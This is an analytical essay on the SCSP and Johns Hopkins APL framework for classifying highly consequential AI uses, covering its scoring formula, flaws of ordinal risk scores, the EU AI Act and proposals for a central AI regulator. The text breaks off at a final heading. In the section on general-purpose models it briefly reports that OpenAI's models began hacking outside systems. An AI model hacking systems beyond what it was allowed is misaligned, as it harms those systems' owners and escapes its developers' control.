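# The SCSP and Johns Hopkins APL Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases

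## What is the framework, and why was it written?

The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* is a 35-page method for deciding which uses of artificial intelligence deserve a regulator's attention. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, published it with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in November 2023. They wrote it for sector regulators, the public bodies that already oversee a single field such as medicines, aviation or banking. The regulator assesses each use case, meaning one application of AI in one setting, such as reading scans in a hospital, rather than the underlying model, which may serve many other purposes. A use case is "highly consequential" if its harms or benefits to society are large enough to need the regulator's attention.

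The framework classifies a use of AI but doesn't tell a regulator what to do about it. The regulator must still decide whether to fund the use, attach conditions to it or ban it. The authors mention a few possibilities, such as encouraging a use whose benefits outweigh its harms, or looking for alternatives or safeguards when the harms outweigh the benefits, but they recommend none of them. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's press release, *Framework Developed by Johns Hopkins APL, Think Tank Assesses AI Impact*, is slightly inconsistent on this point. It describes a highly consequential system as "requiring regulatory action", then says a paragraph later that the framework suggests no such action. The framework itself says only that these uses require attention.

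Within those limits, the scope is wide. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and APL count as AI any computational system that takes over some of the predictions, recommendations, classifications or other decisions that people used to make. They want regulators to assess whole systems rather than components, and to consider the effects of building a system, such as those on the environment and the people who prepare its data, as well as the effects of using it. A regulator can begin an assessment when it foresees a new application, when a developer proposes one, or after a system in use has done something serious enough to prompt a review. SCSP and APL call the document a template and a starting point, and expected it to need more work, particularly from regulators.

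### The two organizations

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in October 2021 and chairs it. SCSP is privately funded and is a subsidiary of the Schmidt family's foundation. Its leaders and some of its staff came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and which closed that same month. SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022) describes the organization's mission as strengthening America's long-term competitiveness while AI and other new technologies change the country's security, economy and society. Nearly all of the report is premised on rivalry with China.

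The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is a research laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. It works mainly for US government agencies, and much of its work is on defense and space. Stephanie Tolbert, a national security analyst, led the study there. The contributors APL lists include a data scientist, a cognitive engineer and several more national security analysts.

Neither organization is a regulator, and both come to the subject from national security rather than from consumer protection or civil rights. That background helps explain the balance they sought. In 2022, SCSP warned against both a "singular focus on minimizing risk" that would stifle investment and carelessness that would cause real harm and then provoke a heavy-handed reaction.

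### Four principles from 2022

A government can regulate AI sector by sector or across all sectors at once. Under the first approach, each existing regulator handles the AI in its own field. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that spots tumors on scans, just as it regulates pacemakers. Under the second, one law covers AI wherever people use it. The European Union took this approach with its AI Act, which covers both programs that help employers hire people and programs that detect cheating in exams, two of the examples in legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

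SCSP favored regulating AI by sector. Its 2022 report contains four principles for an American approach, and the framework restates all of them.

The first is to govern AI use cases and outcomes by sector, on the grounds that a system's risk depends on the context in which people use it. The Special Competitive Studies Project cited an alternative, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill then before Congress that would have required impact assessments for automated decisions in health care, lending and hiring alike. The Project thought a single regulator for so many sectors would be inefficient, but it wanted sectors to share lessons, for example by applying what is learned about the safety of self-driving cars to medical AI.

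The second principle is to empower and modernize existing regulators. SCSP cites two precedents. Aviation regulation did not cover digital avionics when Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, but the agency learned to regulate them as aircraft began to use them. The FDA did much the same with software in medical devices. These are fair precedents, but SCSP acknowledges that agencies may need staff, infrastructure and training they lack, and will get them only if political leaders make AI a priority.

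The third is to focus on high-consequence use cases, since nobody can govern every use of AI. The fourth is to strengthen governance outside regulation, which for SCSP includes voluntary standards, independent audits, journalism, philanthropy and the terms of government contracts.

The framework is meant to make the third principle usable. In 2022 SCSP had only stated the need for a way to identify uses that could cause major harm, such as widespread discrimination or violations of due process. The 2023 document provides a procedure for doing this. A regulator first makes a quick judgment about whether a use could foreseeably have a significant effect on health, safety or fundamental rights, or bring substantial benefits. The regulator does a full assessment only if the answer is yes, scoring harms and benefits in parallel and comparing the results with thresholds it chooses. SCSP and APL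 designed the framework mainly for uses that neither obviously need oversight nor obviously do without it. They also ask regulators to write down their reasons, keep a public registry of the results and review those results periodically.

In its 2022 report, SCSP called for a framework for finding harmful uses, but by the November 2023 report the third principle covered uses that are highly consequential "whether beneficial or harmful".

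### Why benefits count

Rama Elluru, SCSP's senior director for society, explained the change in Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI*, saying that failing to reap the benefits of AI is "actually a big harm in itself."

The hospital scan illustrates her point. The framework lists wrong diagnosis, such as a missed tumor, as a physical harm. It lists more accurate diagnosis, earlier detection and care for patients in places with few doctors as the matching benefits. A regulator who looks only at the harms will count the tumors that the software misses but not those that an overworked radiologist misses without it. Keeping a good system out of hospitals also hurts patients, but this is harder to see because no one can trace the harm to a machine.

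A use can therefore be "highly consequential" without being dangerous. If its harms are slight and its benefits very large, the regulator may want to promote it. In the Special Competitive Studies Project's announcement, Elluru listed the options as incentives for a use, measures to reduce its harms, or an outright ban. The framework adds another option, which is to consider whether a benefit is so valuable that everyone should have fair access to it.

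The argument is sound within its limits, but its choice of audience seems weaker. Many regulators can license, fine or forbid but have no budget for subsidies, so when they find that a use of AI would do enormous good, they may be able to do little except not interfere. That outcome would suit SCSP, which exists to speed up American technology, though this is no reason to think the reasoning is false.

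### The objection to the EU's draft law

The authors wrote the framework with a rival model in mind, the EU AI Act, which was still a draft when the framework appeared. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a text about a month later, on 9 December 2023, and the Official Journal published the law on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online.

Both the draft and the framework are described by their authors as risk-based, meaning that more dangerous uses face stricter regulation. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and APL say their method differs in not relying on "a static list of technologies and applications". Axios reported that they thought the draft's risk categories were too rigid and ignored benefits, and that they wanted something regulators could update more easily than legislation. SCSP had been harsher in 2022, when it called the EU's plan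 a gamble that might stifle innovation through compliance costs. It said that setting up a quality management system could cost up to $400,000. That figure came from a study sponsored by the European Commission, but SCSP took it from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had a stake in the debate.

The AI Act that the EU went on to adopt has two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that already fall under safety legislation, such as toys and medical devices. The second is a list of stand-alone uses in Annex III, and the objection about rigidity can only apply to this list.

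Article 7 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to add, modify, or remove uses in Annex III. It does this through a delegated act, a piece of secondary legislation that enters into force unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). A new use must belong to one of the areas the annex already names and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Adding a dangerous use in a field the annex omits would therefore require an amendment to the Act itself. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

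It would be fairer to call the list "slow" than "static". It changes slowly because legal duties depend on it and companies need to know whether they are on it. A sector regulator using the framework could reclassify a use quickly, but the new classification would have no effect until the regulator took further action. The framework promises certainty to industry and flexibility to regulators, but it is hard to see how companies get much certainty when each regulator sets its own thresholds.

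The criticism about benefits is also oversimplified. Article 7 lists eleven criteria that the Commission must consider when it judges the risk of a use, and the tenth is "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit" to individuals, groups or society at large. Several of the others resemble factors in the framework, including whether the harm falls disproportionately on one group, whether people can opt out, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome.

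The two schemes still treat benefits differently, as the paper said. Under the EU AI Act, a benefit can only count against listing a use as high-risk or in favor of taking it off the list, whereas the framework makes a large benefit enough by itself for a regulator to consider a use. But it is wrong to say that the EU law now in force ignores benefits.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses, which include AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by existing safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay was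 due to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Omnibus did not change Article 7.

The episode gives some support to the framework's approach. To change a few dates, the EU had to pass an amending regulation, which was signed less than four weeks before the old deadline. The framework anticipated this kind of trouble with putting such details into legislation. The EU also moved toward the framework's preferred method in one field when it took AI in machinery out of the main body of the Act and placed it under the existing machinery rules. It called this "a sectoral approach". But the same regulation also widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's central body for AI, so the EU has not made a general shift to regulation by sector.

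### How the authors made it

SCSP and APL held a series of roundtables with government experts and regulators, academics, civil society leaders and people from industry. Staff of the two organizations then wrote the framework and warned that some of the experts might disagree with it. Regulators gave advice, but that doesn't imply that they endorsed the framework.

The staff also reviewed existing American and foreign schemes for classifying AI and managing its risks. SCSP had already named three possible models in 2022: the EU's proposal, a draft risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a classification from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Tolbert said in SCSP's announcement that governments and companies had very little to help them evaluate a system beyond the technical assessment. The authors found plenty of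 guidance on handling an AI system's risks, but no widely accepted way to decide beforehand whether a use mattered enough to society to justify the effort.

The Special Competitive Studies Project and APL adapted the framework's types of harm from a list that Microsoft publishes in its guidance for software designers. The list was a practical choice because it was detailed and public. But Microsoft wrote it for product teams, who want to foresee problems with something they intend to release, while a regulator may have to ask whether anyone should release it at all.

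The authors drew the benefits from a literature review, and their sources are uneven. Some entries cite the Brookings Institution or a 2016 White House report, but those on weather forecasting and natural disasters cite *Top Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from Koenig, a company that sells computer training. The lists of benefits are also shorter than the lists of harms. The authors give ten harms and four benefits under emotional and psychological effects, and three harms and one benefit under liberty. They describe all the lists as illustrations that a regulator can extend. But a regulator who uses them unchanged will start with many more harms to look for than benefits, even though the authors wanted the two to get equal attention.

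## How does a regulator decide whether an AI use is highly consequential?

The procedure has four steps: a preliminary filter, a parallel analysis of harms and benefits, a final decision and periodic reassessment.

A regulator can start a review because of a use it foresees, a developer's project or proposal, or a major effect of a system already in use. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project's one-page summary, the effect can be beneficial, so a regulator could review a system because it had worked unexpectedly well.

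### The preliminary filter

At the filter, the regulator quickly judges whether it foresees significant harms or substantial benefits from the AI use. If it foresees neither, it classifies the use as not highly consequential and ends the assessment.

The test for benefits is stricter than the test for harms. A harm only has to be foreseeable and significant, while a benefit must be one that "should overwhelmingly incentivize" the use. This is odd because the framework aims to give benefits equal attention. When the Special Competitive Studies Project and APL summarize the step a page later, they drop the difference and accept any foreseeable harm or benefit that could affect health, safety or rights. The wording matters because nobody will score a use that fails this filter.

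### What the regulator scores

A use that passes the filter gets a full analysis under ten pairs of headings.

| Area | Harm category | Benefit category |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Physical injury | Physical health |
| Health | Emotional or psychological injury | Emotional or psychological health |
| Services | Opportunity loss | Opportunity access |
| Services | Economic loss | Economic access |
| Rights | Liberty loss | Liberty protection |
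| Rights | Privacy loss | Privacy protection |
| Rights | Negative environmental impact | Positive environmental impact |
| Society | Manipulation | Incentivization |
| Society | Social detriment | Social improvement |
| Performance | Operational degradation | Operational improvement |

Nine of the ten harm categories match those in Microsoft's *harms modeling*, which SCSP and APL adapted. They moved loss of dignity under privacy and added the last row, which covers effects such as fading skills and a faster pace of work.

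Under each heading the regulator identifies specific harms or benefits and scores each one on several factors.

| | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or impact | Scale, scope, disproportionality, duration | Scale, scope, proportionality, duration |
| Likelihood | Probability, frequency, lack of detectability, lack of optionality | Probability, frequency |

Scale means how acute the effect on people is, and scope means how widely it spreads. Duration covers how long the effect lasts and how hard it is to appeal against or recover from. A harm is disproportionate if it falls more heavily on some people than on others. Lack of detectability is the chance that nobody will find and correct a fault in time, and lack of optionality is how little choice people have about being subject to the system.

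Microsoft's template has only four factors and ends in a verbal rating of low, moderate or high. SCSP and APL added the arithmetic.

### The formula

The regulator can score each factor from 1 to 5, where 5 is always bad for a harm and good for a benefit. An appendix gives a way to combine the scores:

**Magnitude = (sum of severity scores ÷ maximum possible) × (sum of likelihood scores ÷ maximum possible)**

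For a benefit, impact scores replace severity scores. Four factors can total at most 20, and two can total at most 10. The magnitude ranges from 0.04, when every score is 1, to a maximum of 1. To score a whole category, the regulator averages the magnitudes of its items, either weighting them equally or giving some more weight.

The framework's appendix lists 53 harms and 34 benefits, so a regulator who scored every factor of every item would need to make 628 judgments. SCSP and APL concede that so many numbers would be cumbersome, and they allow a regulator to score whole categories directly or consider only the most important effects.

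SCSP and APL also let the regulator rank each factor from "very low" to "very high" instead of using numbers, and explain the choice in writing. For this method, they cite the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Verbal ranks avoid false precision, but SCSP and APL give no rule for combining them, so the regulator has to reach the overall rating by discussion.

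### An invented example

Suppose a regulator is assessing software that reads scans in hospitals. Misdiagnosis is one of the five harms in the physical injury category. The scores and reasons below are made up.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 5 | A missed tumor can kill |
| Scope | 3 | Several hospitals use the software |
| Disproportionality | 3 | It misses somewhat more tumors in some groups of patients |
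| Duration | 5 | Nobody can undo a late diagnosis |
| Probability | 3 | Similar software has missed tumors before |
| Frequency | 3 | Errors happen from time to time |
| Lack of detectability | 4 | Radiologists recheck only some of the scans |
| Lack of optionality | 5 | Patients cannot opt out |

The severity scores total 16 out of 20, or 0.80, and the likelihood scores total 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Multiplying the two gives misdiagnosis a magnitude of 0.60.

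The regulator counts bodily injury as part of the misdiagnosis, to avoid counting the same patient twice. The three remaining harms are damage to critical infrastructure, exposure to unhealthy agents and technology-facilitated violence. None of these has much to do with reading scans, so each gets the lowest score on every factor and a magnitude of 0.04. The average magnitude of the four harms is 0.18.

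If the regulator sets its threshold at 0.5, misdiagnosis is well above it and the physical injury category is well below it. A regulator who looked only at the category would conclude that software that could miss a fatal tumor poses little risk of physical injury.

Without the three trivial harms, the category would have scored 0.60. SCSP and APL tell regulators to identify the "relevant" harms, which suggests leaving out trivial ones, but they don't say how relevant a harm must be to count. Their formula then averages all the harms in a category. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other safety-critical industries, describes a related problem. When assessors divide a risk more finely, they get more risks, each with a lower rating. A regulator could split misdiagnosis into a dozen kinds of error and make each look minor, though patients would be in just as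 much danger.

SCSP and APL suggest two ways to handle this. The first is to use a weighted average. In the example, misdiagnosis would need about 82% of the weight to raise the category score to 0.5, and a regulator who chose that weight would already have decided that misdiagnosis was what mattered. The second, which is better, is to let a single harm be enough to make a use highly consequential. This gives the right result for the hospital software, but only because it lets the regulator disregard the category score.

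They prefer categories partly because they think this accounts for interactions between harms. A simple average doesn't, since two harms that make each other worse have the same average as two that don't. NIST describes another approach, treating the worst single impact as the upper limit for a set of separate risks, but warns that this can fail when several happen at once. If the regulator used the highest magnitude as the category's score, the hospital software would get 0.60 without any weights.

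### Rare catastrophes

The formula can also rank an unlikely catastrophe below a moderate harm. A harm with the top score on every severity factor and the bottom score on every likelihood factor has a magnitude of 1.00 × 0.20, or 0.20. A harm that scores 3 on every factor has a magnitude of 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36.

That ranking can be right, because a frequent moderate harm can do more damage than a disaster that will almost certainly never happen. But the regulator can't tell from the scores whether the ranking is right, because a probability score of 1 might mean one chance in a hundred or one in a billion, and a scale score of 5 might mean one death or a million.

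The lack of optionality factor reduces the problem a little. People can rarely opt out of a catastrophe, so this factor would often score 5 even when the others score 1. A score of 5 doubles the likelihood share to 0.40 and ranks the catastrophe just above the middling harm.

### Multiplying ranks

These objections come from working through the formula, not from a published review of the framework. Critics have long objected more generally to this kind of scoring because a score from 1 to 5 is only a rank, which gives the order of things but not the distance between them. A runner who finishes fourth, for example, has not necessarily taken twice as long as the one who finishes second. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that adding or multiplying ranks has no defined mathematical meaning.

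SCSP and APL say much the same in their own document: a 4 is not meant to be exactly twice a 2. Their formula nevertheless counts it as twice a 2. If the five ranks are instead numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, another numbering that Krisper lists, the magnitude of misdiagnosis falls from 0.60 to 0.31, which is below the threshold, even though the regulator's judgments about the hospital software stay the same. The catastrophe and the middling harm, whose scores were far apart, now have the same score.

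Most of the published criticism concerns risk matrices, tables that assign a priority to each combination of severity and frequency. Krisper gives an example based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first leak loses more than fifty pounds a week but gets a medium rating, while the second gets a high one.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. When severe hazards are also rare, a matrix can do worse than chance. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, examined that problem in public health but accepted that matrices can help people discuss which risks are high and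 which are low. In IT security, *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives an example of two scenarios that have the same multiplied score but whose actual risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

The framework's formula is finer-grained than a matrix because the regulator adds up several factors before multiplying. Cox's 10% figure therefore doesn't apply to it, though the objection to multiplying ranks still does. Even so, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* strongly recommends risk matrices to AI companies, mainly because they are easy to use and let companies compare different kinds of risk.

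A rough ranking may be good enough to decide which AI uses need attention. A regulator that ranks a use too high wastes some time. The serious mistake is to miss a rare catastrophe, and this kind of scoring is least reliable in such cases. A simple safeguard would be to look closely at any use with a top score for scale, however unlikely the harm seems.

### Comparing harms with benefits

Harms have four likelihood factors and benefits have two, so their magnitudes are not on the same scale. Suppose the hospital software also detects some tumors earlier, a benefit with the same probability and frequency scores as misdiagnosis and an impact share of 0.80. Its likelihood share is 6 out of 10, or 0.60, so its magnitude is 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.48. Misdiagnosis has a magnitude of 0.60 and so appears to outweigh the benefit.

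The whole gap comes from detectability and optionality. If both scored 1, the magnitude of misdiagnosis would drop to 0.32, less than the magnitude of the benefit.

Whether people can detect or avoid a harm matters, but it is less clear that either factor belongs under likelihood. Krisper, discussing a similar engineering method, questions whether a hazard is less severe just because someone can detect it. SCSP and APL can reply that their detection factor concerns faults that someone could still correct in time, which affects whether the harm happens. Lack of choice is harder to defend as a likelihood factor, since a patient's inability to opt out doesn't make the software more likely to misread that patient's scan.

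SCSP and APL suggest that regulators compare totals but don't require it. A regulator who wants a fair comparison could leave these two factors out of the harm score and consider them separately.

### The cost of flexibility

SCSP and APL's general defense is that the numbers are relative and that regulators should adapt the method to their own sectors. Each regulator decides what counts as a 5, how to weight the categories and where to set the thresholds. This is sensible for a template, but it makes results hard to compare. SCSP and APL expect repeated use of the same template to produce consistency within and between agencies. NIST, however, says the values and meanings of such scores do not carry over to other contexts, so a 0.6 from a medicines regulator may have little in common with a 0.6 from a banking regulator.

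Two experts in the same agency could also disagree. NIST warns that experts can reach significantly different results unless the assessment clearly defines each level or illustrates it with examples. The framework's appendix describes only scores of 1 and 5, and only for whole categories, not for each factor. For physical injury, a 1 means minimal risk, for example because safeguards are adequate, and a 5 means clear risks of harm, for example because safeguards are missing. These descriptions give an expert little help in deciding whether the scope of a misdiagnosis is a 2 or a 4.

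Experts can disagree badly about the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on these and other factors. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored −0.014 for likelihood and −0.001 for severity. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and their disagreement came from different views about what AI should do rather than from carelessness. Three raters in one field are a small sample, but a regulator shouldn't assume that people who fill in the same form will give the same answers.

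AI developers have faced similar criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a company's formula that multiplies frequency by other factors, including duration and detectability. It gives the company 0% on how precisely it defines its method, because the company doesn't make clear how it arrives at each score or map out how a harm would occur.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats that mapping as essential. It calls for assessors to trace each step from a hazard to a harm, then estimate how likely and how damaging that path is, and state the uncertainty. The SCSP and APL framework has no such step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that estimates of likelihood and damage can be compared with a regulator's thresholds and later proved wrong, which is much harder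 with a word like "significantly". Touzet and colleagues also caution that people tend to trust numbers too much when they look precise, and that warning applies equally to a magnitude of 0.60.

A regulator can also account for rare disasters by asking experts how likely each of a range of outcomes is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to divide probability among several levels of severity, each described in detail, over a five-year period. This lets an expert record that a risk will probably do modest damage but has a small chance of doing enormous damage, whereas a single magnitude combines the two possibilities.

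The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University sorts harms, without scoring them, into those that have occurred, are probable, are implied by research, or are speculative. The SCSP and Johns Hopkins APL framework has a probability factor that combines how likely a harm is with whether it has happened before, so a regulator could use CSET's labels to record the strength of the evidence separately.

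These methods take time. NIST notes that a fully quantitative assessment can take more resources than its benefits justify, and a regulator with dozens of uses to sort could hardly build a detailed model of each. The regulator would do better to use the quick scores for most of them and save the modeling for uses that could do extreme harm.

### The final decision

SCSP and APL suggest that regulators ask several questions when making the final decision. Does any category of harm exceed a threshold? Does the total across all categories exceed a separate threshold? Are total harms greater than total benefits, or does one category of harm or benefit outweigh everything on the other side? Do many small effects add up to a significant one? SCSP and APL propose no values for the thresholds and no rule for what to do when the answers conflict.

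Comparing the totals is the least useful of these because it measures the balance between harms and benefits, not how much is at stake. A trivial use whose tiny harms slightly exceed its tiny benefits would get a "yes", while a use with enormous harms and equally enormous benefits would get a "no", although it plainly needs a regulator's attention.

After classifying a use, the regulator should check periodically whether the system, or the way people use it, has changed. It can do this for a single product, such as a medical device, or for a whole class, such as AI that approves credit. SCSP and APL recommend these checks especially for effects on jobs, housing, insurance and education, which are hard to predict before people start using a system. They leave open whether the regulator should do the checking or companies should report changes themselves, much as companies report defective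 products.

### Records and the registry

SCSP and APL ask regulators to record when they made each assessment, how they reached each decision and, if they stopped at the filter, why. They also ask for the baselines behind the scores, such as a legal limit or the harm that people cause when they do the same job without AI. For the hospital software, the obvious baseline is how often radiologists miss tumors on their own. Without it, no one can tell from a misdiagnosis score of 0.60 whether the software is worse than radiologists working alone.

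The last recommendation is a public registry listing the uses that regulators have assessed and how they classified each one. The public could comment on entries and report changes that call for a new assessment, and companies could see how regulators evaluate systems like theirs. In the Special Competitive Studies Project's announcement, Stephanie Tolbert of APL said she hoped the framework would lead to such a registry.

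If regulators published only the classification, outsiders couldn't tell whether a use had avoided the "highly consequential" label because its harms were small or because averaging had hidden large ones. They would also need to see the scores, weights and baselines. SCSP and APL allow exceptions for national security and "justified industry secrecy", but they don't say what would justify secrecy or who would decide.

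## Should existing regulators make the decision, or a new AI authority?

For most uses of AI, the regulator that already oversees the field is a better judge than a new AI authority would be, and the framework leaves the decision to that regulator. The case for relying on existing regulators is weakest for the large models that companies adapt to thousands of uses, because some of their dangers appear before anyone has chosen a use. By late 2026, the American debate about a new regulator was mostly about those models.

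### The case for sector regulators

Image-recognition software does little harm if it mislabels a holiday photograph, but a patient may die if the same software misses a tumor. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Defining High-Risk, High-Reward AI*, US policymakers broadly accept that the rules should depend on the setting, yet agencies and Congress have given companies only limited guidance on which uses are high-risk.

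Sector regulators also know their fields. A medical device regulator can find out how often radiologists miss tumors, how hospitals choose software and what happens to a patient whose diagnosis comes six months late. A new AI agency would have to hire people who know these things, or ask the regulator that already employs them.

The Special Competitive Studies Project and APL add that risk thresholds differ by sector and use. Medicines regulators approve chemotherapy drugs that make many patients very ill, because untreated cancer is worse, but a toy regulator would not accept a toy that did the same. A single AI agency with one threshold would be too strict for some fields or too lax for others.

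### SCSP's own proposals for a central authority

SCSP and APL assume in the framework that sector regulators will use the method, but they don't argue against creating a new agency. SCSP had spent part of 2023 working out what one might look like. Axios summarized the framework that year as holding that existing regulators, working sector by sector, are best placed to address AI's impacts. That summary fits the principles SCSP set out in 2022 better than it fits the framework.

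In June 2023, five months before the framework, SCSP set out the choices in its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo*. It divided the work into identifying highly consequential uses and regulating them. SCSP thought existing regulators could do both in their own fields. A new authority could regulate directly, or it could give existing regulators guidance so that their rules had the same foundation. It would also collect AI tools that needed review and send each one to the right regulator.

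| Location | What it could do | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New standalone agency | Set baseline rules across government | Keeps expertise in one place, with no older duties to compete for attention | Could pull work away from the regulators who know each field, and would cost the most to set up |
| Office in an existing agency, such as the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Set baseline rules across government | Cheaper and quicker, and can draw on the host's legal powers | The host's older priorities could shape its work, and other agencies might not see it as neutral |
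| Office in the Executive Office of the President | Issue guidance and coordinate, but not regulate | Sits on neutral ground and leaves regulation to the agencies with the expertise | Cannot make independent agencies follow its guidance |

SCSP worried that sector regulators would accept a central body's conclusions without checking them, leaving the public to pay for a second review that wasn't done.

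Some US agencies answer directly to the president, while others, such as the FTC, are independent. SCSP also wrote that neither kind could legally compel the other, so a new agency could achieve voluntary coordination at best. That weakens one of the main reasons for creating it, getting every regulator to apply the same standard.

The memo also describes four staffing models. Permanent officials would build up knowledge inside government and have fewer conflicts of interest, but they would be expensive and might lose touch with industry. A small permanent core could instead work with fellows on loan from companies and universities, who would know the latest technology but might take a competitor's secrets back to their employers. Outside experts on contract would cost less but might not have enough time for difficult reviews. The core staff could also rely on a federally funded research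 center, an outside organization that does research for the government. This would preserve expertise between projects but might not save money. SCSP did not choose among the four models.

SCSP came closer to a position in September 2023, when its *Governance of Generative AI* listed five actions for the United States in order of urgency. The fourth is to "consider establishing a centralized AI authority" over time, to handle issues that cut across sectors and fill the gaps between regulators. SCSP ranked this below protecting elections from faked media, helping regulators identify highly consequential uses, and dealing with foreign platforms such as TikTok. SCSP adds in an endnote that immediate action should go ahead while the government explores the longer-term goal of a new authority.

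SCSP therefore saw a central authority as a possible later addition to the sector regulators. The framework, published two months later, carries out the second item on the list. In September, SCSP had included the central authority in its principle about modernizing existing regulators, but the framework restates that principle without it. Although the omission may mean little in a document about classification, it makes SCSP look more settled on the question than it was.

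### Where sector regulators fall short

Some uses, such as faked audio and video of election candidates, fall between regulators. In September 2023, SCSP asked Congress to name a lead agency to warn the public about such fakes and to clarify the Federal Election Commission's power to regulate them. It also noted that domestic agencies would identify fakes made in the United States, while intelligence agencies would handle foreign ones. That division is hard to apply when nobody knows who made a video.

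Some harms on the framework's list have no obvious regulator. Banking regulators can handle credit discrimination, but it is hard to say who regulates "social alienation" or addiction to a chatbot. Even a good scoring method doesn't help until a regulator decides that the AI use falls under its authority.

Regulators also need people who understand AI. In June 2023, SCSP said that existing regulators had the capacity to identify and regulate highly consequential uses in their fields. By September, it said they would need more in-house expertise in data science and AI, and new capabilities for investigating AI. A central team could serve dozens of agencies that couldn't each afford their own, but a new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, says that people who can properly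 test advanced models are the scarcest resource, and that expertise has increasingly moved to private companies. The shortage is a good reason for agencies to share experts, which they could do without a new regulator.

Another weakness of using existing regulators is that they rely on old laws. SCSP warned in 2023 that judges were becoming less willing to defer to agencies' interpretations of their own powers. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, so a regulator that stretches an old statute to cover AI now runs a greater risk of losing in court. Congress could write new powers over AI for a new authority, but it could also give those powers to an existing regulator.

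Standards will also vary. A company that sells the same chatbot to banks and hospitals might find that one regulator considers it highly consequential and the other doesn't. Sometimes the disagreement would be justified, since the dangers differ, but an outsider couldn't easily tell when it was arbitrary.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and APL rely on their shared template to keep regulators consistent. In September, SCSP proposed that the White House's science and budget offices, or an equivalent body, give regulators tools like this that are flexible enough for each sector but can be standardized.

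Agencies that use the same form can still mean different things by the same score. A central office could reduce these differences by publishing worked examples and checking a sample of each agency's scores. It wouldn't need the power to regulate, so an office in the Executive Office of the President might be enough.

### Models that have no single use

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are a harder problem. The framework starts with one application in one setting, but a hospital, a bank and a school may all use products built on the same model. A flaw in the model can affect all of them at once, while each regulator sees only the effects in its own field.

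Some dangers also arise before a model is built into any product. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous once its developer has trained it, whether or not a hospital ever buys it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Nobody would have submitted that hacking to a regulator as a proposed use case.

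SCSP and APL offer a partial reply by asking regulators to consider unintended uses, and the effects of building a system as well as using it. This works for the foreseeable misuse of a known product, but much less well for a model that can do thousands of jobs, because a regulator can't list them all in advance, let alone score them.

SCSP had already made proposals that applied to models rather than uses. In September 2023 it suggested that Congress require companies to disclose information about their commercial generative models and the data used to train them. It also proposed an international forum in which a country could earn a vote by being home to a company that had trained a model using more than a set amount of computation.

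The US government has since begun to assess models by what they can do. An executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and decide which count as "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The work involves the Treasury and the departments responsible for defense, homeland security and commerce, so the government didn't need a new agency to start.

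But the order has little force. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats it as a sign that the administration had little desire to regulate the industry, even after a "brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order is voluntary and disclaims any power to license models, but cautions that companies could come to feel obliged to accept its pre-release reviews.

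Testing models can't replace classifying their uses, because regulators can't learn from a test of hacking ability whether radiologists will recheck a scan. It would be better for a central body to examine the most capable models and for sector regulators to examine what people do with them. SCSP suggested a similar arrangement in September 2023, although it was concerned more with gaps and overlaps between sectors than with testing models.

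### A FINRA for AI

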